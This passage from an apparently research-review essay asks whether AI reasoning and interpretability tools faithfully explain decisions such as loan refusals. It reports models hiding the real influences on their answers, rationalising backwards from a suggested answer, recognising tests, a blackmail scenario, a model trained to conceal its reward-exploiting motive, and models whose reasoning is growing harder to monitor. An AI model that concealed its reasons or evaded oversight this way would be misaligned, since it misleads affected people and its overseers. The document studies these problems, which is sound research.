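The effect of the written reasoning on the answer varied by task. It changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems. On the easiest science questions, the model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, which suggests that the model was not using the extra tokens for unstated calculations. Rewording the reasoning did not reduce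 accuracy, so the wording probably did not contain a hidden code. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on what they had written.

Jia and Mu (2026) examined the effect of difficulty more closely in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that Google's Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there.

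| Questions | Accuracy without interference | Wrong answer after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exams in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The reasoning mattered more on the harder tasks, although the comparison is imperfect because the researchers altered numbers in the mathematics and statements in the other two sets. When they planted wrong numbers in harder arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the answers were wrong. Among exam questions in the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for school psychology to 53.7% for a subject called "global facts".

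A model that often fails on hard puzzles could also have gone wrong without following the planted error. Jia and Mu partly rule this out by showing that wrong continuations reused more words from the planted errors than continuations that ignored the errors. A right answer is even harder to interpret, since the model may have ignored the faulty step or noticed and corrected it. The judge classed between 4% and 89% of right answers as ignoring the error, depending on its instructions. Planted errors spread much less overall in a small reasoning model. All the models in the study have fewer than ten billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about the largest current models, though the pattern is consistent with what Lanham and colleagues found in a much bigger model.

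Tests of this kind show whether the written reasoning affects the answer, but it can do so without accurately explaining the answer. Suppose an applicant's postcode makes the bank's model write "her income is too low", and that sentence leads the model to reject her application. Deleting the sentence would change the decision, so the reasoning would pass the test even though it hides the role of the postcode.

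### Is an omission the same as a falsehood?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text cannot list everything that happens in a large network, so a hint may be missing because the explanation is condensed. In three small models, they found that at least 80% of the chains of thought failed the hint test. In one follow-up test, replacing the failed chains with dots changed up to 60% of the answers, depending on the model and the type of hint, which means that many of these chains affected the answers.

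They also had each model write many chains for the same question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it rose to almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in the metadata or in a pattern of marked answers, writing more chains hardly raised that chance. They conclude that chains often left out the professor's hint because a single chain includes only some of the influences on an answer, while the other hints seldom appeared in any chain.

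Their most informative experiment separates two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. Let p(question, chain) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, and compare:

- direct effect = p(question with hint, original chain) − p(question without hint, original chain)
- indirect effect = p(question without hint, chain written under the hint) − p(question without hint, original chain)

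The second line removes the hint from the question but keeps the reasoning that the model wrote while the hint was there. With the professor's hint, this reasoning made the hinted answer more likely in all three models, even though it never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer and did not just justify a decision already made.

However, the 90% figure depends on a model that judged whether each chain mentioned the hint, and that model performed poorly. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of the other tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words and got the same results.

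Their objection is right about what the hint test measures, but it is little help to a refused applicant. By Barez and colleagues' definition, an explanation that omits a critical factor is unfaithful, whether the factor was concealed or left out for lack of space. The mechanism in the experiment with the two routes is also rather worrying, because a hidden influence produces respectable arguments and those arguments then produce the decision. It also doesn't help the applicant that one of 16 drafts would have named the real reason, because she gets only one letter, and neither she nor the bank knows which draft it came from.

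### Loans, jobs and university places

Names, addresses and other details in a loan file can have the same effect on a model as a planted hint. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built software to find influences that models do not mention. A language model reads a few applications and proposes traits that might affect the decision. The software then produces two versions of each application that differ in one trait, and has the model under test decide both. It reports a trait if one version does significantly better and the reasoning cites the trait in no more than 30% of the cases where the two decisions differ.

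The researchers tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, and 1,500 synthetic university applications. For the loans, they found these mostly unmentioned influences:

| Version of the application that did better | Models affected | Gain in approval rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Ethnic minority rather than majority | 2 of 7 | 2.0–6.0 |
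| Minority religion rather than majority religion | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |
| Proficient rather than poor English | 3 of 7 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Formal rather than informal tone | 2 of 7 | 3.3–4.4 |

In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one application and approved the other. The stated reason for the refusal was that the debts were too high relative to income, and for the approval, that good creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Each explanation is plausible by itself, and only the comparison reveals that something else influenced the decisions. Of the loan decisions that changed with religion, 12.4% came with reasoning that gave religion as a factor. Shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment likewise talked about the quality of the stockings when the stockings' position had influenced their choice.

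A model's decisions can vary by chance, so a single reversed decision does not prove that religion caused it. The software therefore counts reversals in both directions. If the model approved 192 of the 2,500 applicants only in the minority version and 100 only in the other, the approval rate would be 3.7 percentage points higher in the minority version. This would show that the model uses religion, but not which of the 292 applicants it affected. To explain one refusal, the bank would have to run that applicant's file many times in both versions.

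In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names that sounded Black, by about 3 to 5 points each. Arcuschin and colleagues cite an earlier study by Karvonen and Marks that used the same CVs and found effects of 6 to 12 points. They think their own figures are lower partly because reasoning before a decision reduces the bias. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) finds a similar preference for female and Black candidates across 29 models, but a penalty for disabled ones. That study measures hiring decisions, not how often the reasoning mentions these traits.

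A model can also mention a trait but misstate its influence. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic traits far more often than the other models, sometimes adding that they were irrelevant to the loan. The software counts such a dismissal as a mention and removes the trait from the list. If the trait did influence the decision, the dismissal is false and worse than silence, so the study may understate how often the reasoning misleads. It may overstate the problem in other cases, because rewriting an application to change one trait can accidentally change others. The loan and university applications were also artificial.

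Searching the reasoning for prejudiced statements is a poor substitute for such comparisons. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and the answers of five models, and found that the correlation between the two was below 0.6 in most cases. A bank's model could still discriminate even if the bank read all of its reasoning and found nothing objectionable.

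### When the model has to write things down

The research organisation METR argues that this criticism sets the wrong standard. Its post *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) compares the chain to a scratchpad. A model can use a simple hint without writing about it, so there is no reason to expect the chain to mention it. If using a hint takes several steps, the model needs to work through them on the scratchpad, where they should be visible.

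To test this, METR chose mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, and required numerical answers to make guessing impractical. It then gave the model one of 131 clues. The simple ones stated the answer. For a harder one, the model had to read an email exchange, solve a riddle about a donkey eating pasta, and add four. METR also measured how well each model could decode each clue without writing out its reasoning.

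METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without working through it in writing. Only three runs plausibly contained neither the steps nor a statement that the model was using a clue, and METR suspects that even those may have been misclassified. A second model, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that had not.

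*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* repeats a related experiment on newer models from several companies. The original tested only Google's Gemini models. The newer models seldom followed complicated hints, and when they did, they reasoned about them openly. The author notes that this does not show whether the models failed to decode the other hints or were less inclined to use them. The paper also distinguishes how easily a hint sways a model from how well the model conceals that influence. A model that rarely follows hints but hides their influence when it does would look safe in a test that combined the two.

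METR makes a good case for monitoring, which means checking many chains of thought for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* likewise concludes that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than looking only at a model's actions and outputs. But this case does not carry over to letters that explain decisions to refused applicants, for several reasons.

METR's near-perfect figure depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In one of its invented examples, the model says that the numbers came to it in a dream and then does the clue's calculation step by step. This counts as faithful because the reasoning includes the steps. A specialist can see from them what happened, but an applicant would believe the stated reason. METR also applied a stricter test, whether the reasoning mentions the clue, and found that models were unreliable even with complicated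 clues.

The task also made detection easy. Solving a hard mathematics problem takes a long derivation, so a missing one suggests that the answer was copied. This check doesn't work for a loan refusal, because nearly every file contains a debt or a gap in employment that could be given as the reason. Using a name or a religion also takes no working out, which makes it a trivial clue in METR's terms. Such clues often go unmentioned, which is consistent with what Arcuschin and colleagues found in the loan decisions.

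Even a good detector would raise many false alarms if hidden influences were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 decisions rest on a hidden influence. With METR's error rates, the detector would flag about 99 of them and 376 of the other decisions, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. An auditor could follow up 475 cases, but an applicant could not learn from the alarm alone why the bank refused her.

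### Newer models can do more without writing

METR's argument depends on models needing a chain of thought, and they need it less as they improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, finds that models get better at solving problems without a chain of thought as their initial training makes them better at predicting text, which is measured by lower perplexity. Some changes in network design also help. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can make it better at controlling what its chain of thought contains, and so can training on text that other models wrote.

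These abilities are indirect measures, as OpenAI acknowledges, because a model that could solve a problem without writing out its steps may still write them. Together, though, they indicate that reading the chain of thought will tell people less about more intelligent models. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles evidence from several developers that models with lower perplexity consistently do more without written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that tests of models before their release indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

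For a bank, this means evidence about an old model may not hold for its replacement. Today's model might have to work through written steps to decide a complicated application, such as one from someone with three businesses and income in two currencies. A later model might decide the same application without relying on written steps, as it would a simple one, and still produce equally long reasoning.

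### What reaches the user

A raw chain of thought can also be hard to read. In Young's tests, the median chain for a multiple-choice question ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens (roughly 600 to 2,900 words), and longer chains were not consistently more faithful. An applicant would have to find the decisive sentence in several pages of false starts. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) also cites evidence from activations that models often reach an answer early and keep writing, so much of that text may have no effect on the answer.

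If developers reward a model only for correct answers, its written reasoning can become unreadable, because nothing in the training keeps it readable. Young gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers trained it this way and reported that its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. Young also cites research showing that models can encode information in the wording of their reasoning in ways a human reader would miss. Lanham and colleagues found no sign of this in their 2023 rewording test, but they tested only one model, which had not been trained to reason at length.

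Most users read only the final answer, which is much shorter than the chain. Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

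About 12% of the reasoning chains and 67% of the answers lacked any trace of the hint. Most of the loss occurred between the reasoning and the answer meant for the user. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case, with hint-related words in 93% of its reasoning chains but in none of its 819 answers. A bank that copied only such a model's final answer into its letters would discard the only text where the real influence might have appeared.

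The percentages are uncertain because searching for words is crude. "Source" and "evaluation" count as signs of certain hints, and a long chain of reasoning is more likely than a short answer to contain them by accident. But length cannot explain why the models differ so much. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, although cut-off answers may have inflated the second figure slightly. The results also varied by type of hint: the words appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of cases where models followed the professor, and only in the reasoning in 72.2% of cases where they followed a supposed earlier answer of their own.

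Some developers show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Young's figures do not measure what these summaries lose, because a model writes its final answer to respond to the question, not to summarize its chain. But a summary made from the chain alone cannot restore a postcode that the chain left out, and it can drop one that the chain contained. How much it drops depends on what the summarizing program is required to keep. A summary that always listed the personal details mentioned in the chain could be short and still keep most of what an applicant needs to contest the decision. One that kept only the main argument would turn "the postcode is a concern, and the debts are also rather high" into "the debts are too high". Compression within the chain does similar damage, but *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training can substantially repair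 it.

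## Can a model's internal states be translated into readable text without loss?

A model's written reasoning can leave out an applicant's postcode even if the postcode affected the decision. Any such effect would have passed through the model's activations, so a correct account of the activations would reveal it. But nobody can read activations directly, because they are lists of numbers, and a language model produces a new list for every token at every layer.

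Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two methods for making activations readable. Its attribution graphs (2025) map the steps that lead to one output, and its natural language autoencoders (2026) describe a single internal state in English. Both methods lose information. Experiments with autoencoders show that a description can keep most of the information even when nearly all its claims are false.

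### How an attribution graph traces a computation

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a stand-in for the model. For a given prompt, the researchers:

1. replace the model's neurons with a larger set of units, trained to reproduce the neurons' combined output with only a few units active at a time;
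2. add fixed correction terms wherever the stand-in's numbers differ from the model's, so that both give exactly the same output for this prompt;
3. calculate how strongly each active unit pushes later units and the output up or down;
4. draw the units as nodes and these influences as arrows, and delete the least important ones;
5. label the remaining units by looking at texts that activate them, such as texts about Texas or sums with a number ending in 6.

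The arrow from unit s to unit t has strength aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is how active s is and wₛₜ is the strength of their connection on this prompt. Before the researchers delete anything, the arrows into a unit add up to its total input. The correction terms are often large. Without them, the best stand-in for a small research model predicted the same next token as that model in only half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest ones.

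Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have added 36 and 59 by the method taught in school, but such a graph showed that it hadn't. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two main paths in the graph. One adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and gets a sum near 92. The other adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 and gets a sum ending in 5, and the two results combine to give 95.

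Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing the units for "ends in 6" in the model itself. The model then gave 98 with high confidence. Only the last digit had changed, as one would expect if separate paths produce the last digit and the tens digit. The new last digits did not follow a consistent pattern. Adding 9 to 9 would give the 8 in 98, but suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would suggest.

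Lindsey and colleagues attribute the false account to how models learn. A model learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through a different process, so its explanation need not match how it adds.

They also found the model working backwards from an answer suggested by the user. The user asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said that a calculation by hand had given 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but according to the graph it had divided the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written working changed to arrive at the new one. If a bank's model settled on a refusal first and then selected debts to justify it, a graph might reveal this in the same way.

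### What the readable version leaves out

A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. The standard settings keep only about one in ten nodes and one in 500 arrows, which reduces the share of the model's behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym. Their measure, completeness, is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the remaining nodes account for.

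| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The first 99 deletions in the table reduced completeness by 4 percentage points, while the last 28 reduced it by 12. A graph with 27 nodes is still hard to read, so the researchers grouped related nodes by hand and published diagrams with a few labelled boxes. They did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because they had deliberately left out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as units that only indicate that the prompt is about mathematics.

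A more serious omission is that the graphs show which information the model moved from one part of the text to another, but not why it moved that information. In one example, the model was asked when the Second World War ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865), and it answered B. The graph traces this answer to units that mark B as correct, but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. For a loan file, a graph might trace a refusal to the paragraph about debts without showing why that paragraph outweighed the one about savings.

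The correction terms leave another gap because they have an effect but no interpretation. When a user scrambled the spelling in a request for malicious software, the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were correction terms, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They conclude that a faithful description would apparently require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", which fits the argument that short explanations of complex models lose accuracy. When the method works, a trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture.

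A graph can also be wrong about the parts it includes. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of stand-in for the model on the puzzle "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to what?" In one kind, each unit can affect only its own layer, and the graph showed a chain of seven Copenhagen units. In the kind they prefer, a unit can affect all later layers, and the graph reduced the chain to units in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but if the model itself goes through a chain of steps in which Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other, the shorter graph omits those steps.

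*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* finds this fault in a small logical model whose workings were known. The stand-in replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts, but its outputs still matched the model's. A common training penalty, which keeps most units inactive to make the result readable, can encourage such shortcuts. Preliminary evidence from real language models suggests that training a stand-in to be readable can make the explanation false as well as incomplete.

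Direct interventions in the model, like the one that turned 95 into 98, are therefore better evidence than the graph alone. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one unit on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching the first unit off. The stand-in's predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

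An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one of which compresses data while the other restores it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the compressed form is English text. The process has four steps:

1. The model under study reads a text, and software copies its activation h at one token and one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network.
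2. The verbaliser, a modified copy of the model, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z.
3. The reconstructor, made from the early layers of another copy, receives only z and produces a list of numbers ĥ.
4. The software measures how far ĥ is from h.

The loss is the average squared distance over many activations:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

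FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A system that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder gives an error of 0.15, the autoencoder's score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7.

Training improves both networks at once. The reconstructor learns to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that lead to small errors more likely.

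Training can't start from plain copies of the model, because a verbaliser that has never received an activation writes nonsense. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each to predict the next word. Claude had only the text, not the activations, so its answers were guesses. Training both networks on these guesses produced a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In some early experiments without this stage, the descriptions became garbled even though the score rose.

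After full training, the autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, which means they still lost 20% to 40% of the variance. Each further gain of the same size takes more training steps than the last, because the score rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Each description is also about 500 tokens long and covers only one activation. Describing every token of a 3,000-token loan file at a single layer would take 1.5 million tokens, or over a million words. Nobody would read all of that, even though each sentence is readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Somebody has to choose which descriptions to read, and if a bank chooses, it could pick the harmless ones.

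### What the descriptions revealed

Descriptions have nevertheless helped researchers find things that the models' own answers did not reveal. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The descriptions at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit", before the model had written any of the next one. The researchers then edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model's line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the description had captured something that influenced the output.

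In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language.

The descriptions also contained signs that a model was treating a task as a test, even when the model had not written that it was. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs for 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that developers use to compare models. The rate was 16% in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions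 while programming, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In ordinary conversations on Claude's website, the rate was under 1%.

These percentages depend on the counting method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions from 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if at least one description referred to a test, so sampling more tokens could have given higher percentages. They therefore use the rates only for comparison. The comparisons mostly came out as expected. The rate rose when they pushed the model's activations towards those for a prompt that announced a test, and fell when they pushed the other way. After they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to sound more realistic, the rate was lower or unchanged in all eleven, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

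The method also missed clear cases. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Claude's written output mentioned suspecting a test more often than the descriptions did. Sampling only 50 tokens explains part of this gap, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. A description that doesn't mention a postcode is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the postcode.

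Anthropic also tested autoencoders in an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Its false beliefs about these biases came from invented documents about an Oxford study. As a result, the model had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and it had learned to hide the reason for them. An AI agent acting as auditor won if it discovered the common cause of these habits. Without access to the training data, agents with an autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time, while those without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining activations.

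That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of their attempts. The autoencoder helped them connect the habits to their cause, but not find significantly more of the habits. Text from autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases of the model but not reward models, so an auditor who read only that text would have missed the cause of the biases.

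### Invented details

The descriptions often contain details that are not in the text the model was reading. For example, one description of the carrot couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims and compare each claim with the text.

| Type of claim | Example | Share that the text supported |
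|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named person or thing | It mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | It contains a certain quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For instance, one description named a famous Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that chronicle.

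The researchers found two partial ways to tell true claims from false ones. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the damage varied too much to show whether an individual claim was true.

A refused applicant needs specific details to find an error, such as the name of a particular lender or postcode, and a general theme such as debts doesn't supply them. But claims of this specific kind were false about three times in four. The rates come from general text and might differ for loan files.

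The table covers only claims about what the text contains, which anyone can check by reading the text. A claim about what the model was doing, such as "it is about to refuse because of the postcode", can't be checked this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could infer things that the activation does not contain. Because the verbaliser is a capable language model, it can supply a typical reason even if an activation encodes only "loan application" and "refusal". The description would then be a post-hoc rationalisation by a second model, although it would look like a reading of the first.

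More training does not seem to reduce false claims. For the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed about the same while reconstruction improved. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Yet the descriptions also became more informative, in that another model could make better predictions from them.

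### How false sentences can preserve information

A description can become more informative about a model's activations while becoming less true, because the reconstructor can work from false sentences as long as they vary consistently with the activations.

Suppose a verbaliser describing the activations of a bank's model writes "income" whenever an activation encodes the applicant's postcode, and "postcode" whenever it encodes income. The reconstructor was trained alongside the verbaliser and has learned to reverse the swap, so the pair can score a perfect 1.0 even though every description is false.

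The same trick works for any set of descriptions. The verbaliser can swap them using any one-to-one code, and the loss does not change if the reconstructor reverses the code first. This is because the formula for the loss contains h and ĥ but no term for what z means in English.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, also distinguish between identifying an activation and explaining it. Reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but a text can pass this test while wrongly explaining what the activation does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests single claims by reversing them and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. If it gets much worse, the reconstructor used the claim, but the paper reports that this can happen even when the claim is false.

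Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by rewording descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so it is unlikely that the verbaliser's choice of words or their order carried much hidden information. But such a test can't detect a false meaning, because if a description wrongly refers to income instead of postcode, its French translation will contain the same error.

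The descriptions stay somewhat close to the truth mainly because of how training begins. Both networks start as copies of a model already trained on English, they first learn from Claude's guesses about the text, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from its starting style. Researchers outside Anthropic tested how much depends on the guesses. They trained one autoencoder normally on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. For another, they told Claude to write false statements related to each text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

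They then gave both autoencoders the same reinforcement training and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts, with partial credit for partly true claims.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before reinforcement | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true of the text before reinforcement | 21% | 0.08% |
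| Claims judged true of the text after reinforcement | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By reconstruction score, the two finished autoencoders are almost equally good, yet one made true claims about ten times as often as the other. Reinforcement also made the normal autoencoder less truthful while its score rose. (The researchers call the true claims "plausible", because a claim can be true of the text without being true of what the model computed.)

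False descriptions may work so well for two reasons. First, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to invent everything else, and the activation at the last token depends heavily on that word. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last token, still reached 0.67. Second, the false statements were systematic. If texts about textiles always lead to false statements about textiles, the reconstructor can still recover the subject.

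Training did remove some kinds of falsehood. In another version, the researchers ended every one of Claude's guesses with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser copied the sentence at first, but stopped after fewer than 100 of the 780 training steps. Because the sentence was identical in every description, it gave the reconstructor no information and took up space. Training therefore selects text for its usefulness to the reconstructor, whether or not the text is true.

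Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and the researchers used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic did for the same model. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 made far more true claims, so 7.6% is a poor guide to what larger autoencoders can do. But the Opus autoencoder had a lower reconstruction score than the Qwen one (0.61 versus 0.70), so a high score is not evidence that a description is true.

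A description can also be true without preserving much of the information in an activation. "The file mentions a postcode" may be correct even though it leaves out nearly everything else. A person who wants to contest a refusal can use a short true statement like this. If a description preserved all the information but its sentences were false, it would help only someone who had the reconstructor needed to recover the activation from the text.

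### Rewarding true statements

One remedy for a loss that doesn't measure truth is to add truth to the reward. An independent experiment did this with Qwen 3.6-27B, a newer and larger open model. Software picked out the names, numbers and other specific items in each description and searched for them in the original text. The share it found became part of the verbaliser's reward. For example, if a description mentions "Vienna" and "€14,000" but the text contains only "Vienna", the description scores 0.5 on this part of the reward.

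Before the change, a language model acting as judge found that the text did not support about 90% of the specific claims. Yet the reconstruction relied mostly on those claims. Replacing names, numbers and quotations with others of the same type lowered the explained variance by 0.22 on average, while changing the topics and style but keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.07. Even wrong names apparently gave the reconstructor compact information about which activation to produce.

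After 800 further training steps with the new reward, the share of specific items that appeared in the text rose from 12% to 42%, while the variance explained rose only from 0.413 to 0.419. The verbaliser's output now conveyed about the same information with fewer false details, so at least some of the earlier false ones were unnecessary.

This result is promising, but it comes from one model, and more than half of the specific items were still missing from the text. A verbaliser can also raise its reward by copying names from the source text, whether or not the model used them. A description of a loan file could pass the check because it contains the applicant's real postcode, yet wrongly describe the postcode as having no effect on the decision. To detect that error, someone would have to change the postcode, or the part of the activation that encodes it, and see whether the decision changes.

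## How can anyone check that an explanation is faithful?

An authority can enforce a duty of faithfulness only if somebody can tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. For a points scorecard this is easy, because an official can add up the deductions and compare them with the letter explaining the decision. A neural network contains no such list, and its activations are numbers rather than written reasons that an official could compare with the letter. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation directly.

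Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by checking what should happen if an explanation is faithful. If a letter gives low income as the reason for a refusal, the model should decide differently when the income is higher. If a model's written reasoning led to a refusal, changing the reasoning should change the decision. Each test relies on an assumption that can be false. For example, a model might refuse anyone with a low income and also anyone with a recent default. An applicant with both would still be refused after a pay rise, even though a letter that named her income was right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the tests make different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

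### Predicting the model's other decisions

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two tests of simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps a reader predict a model's outputs. In forward simulation, the reader sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. This is trivial if the explanation states the output, for example by ending with "so I would refuse". In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees the original input, output and explanation, and predicts the model's output for an altered input.

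Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used counterfactual simulation to test 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A typical case went as follows:

1. The model read a patient's details, said whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer.
2. The researchers picked another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age.
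3. A second language model, the predictor, saw both records and the first answer, and guessed how the first model would answer for the other patient.
4. The predictor guessed again after reading the explanation.
5. The researchers ran the first model on the other record and marked both guesses.

They did this for 7,000 pairs of records from seven datasets on health, business and ethics, and averaged the results of five predictors. Their measure is the normalised simulatability gain:

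gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without the explanations and 82.05% with them. The explanations cut the error rate from 27.5% to 17.95%, so the gain, which is the share of errors eliminated, is 34.7%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the guesses worse.

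The gains ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which is also small. Larger models had larger gains within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models. No explanation could have reached 100%, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. For Qwen 3 32B, which gained 35.6%, the researchers estimated a maximum of 77.8%.

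Some explanations can mislead even when the average gain is positive. Between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The average gain on moral dilemmas like this one was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on moral dilemmas was −30.4%.

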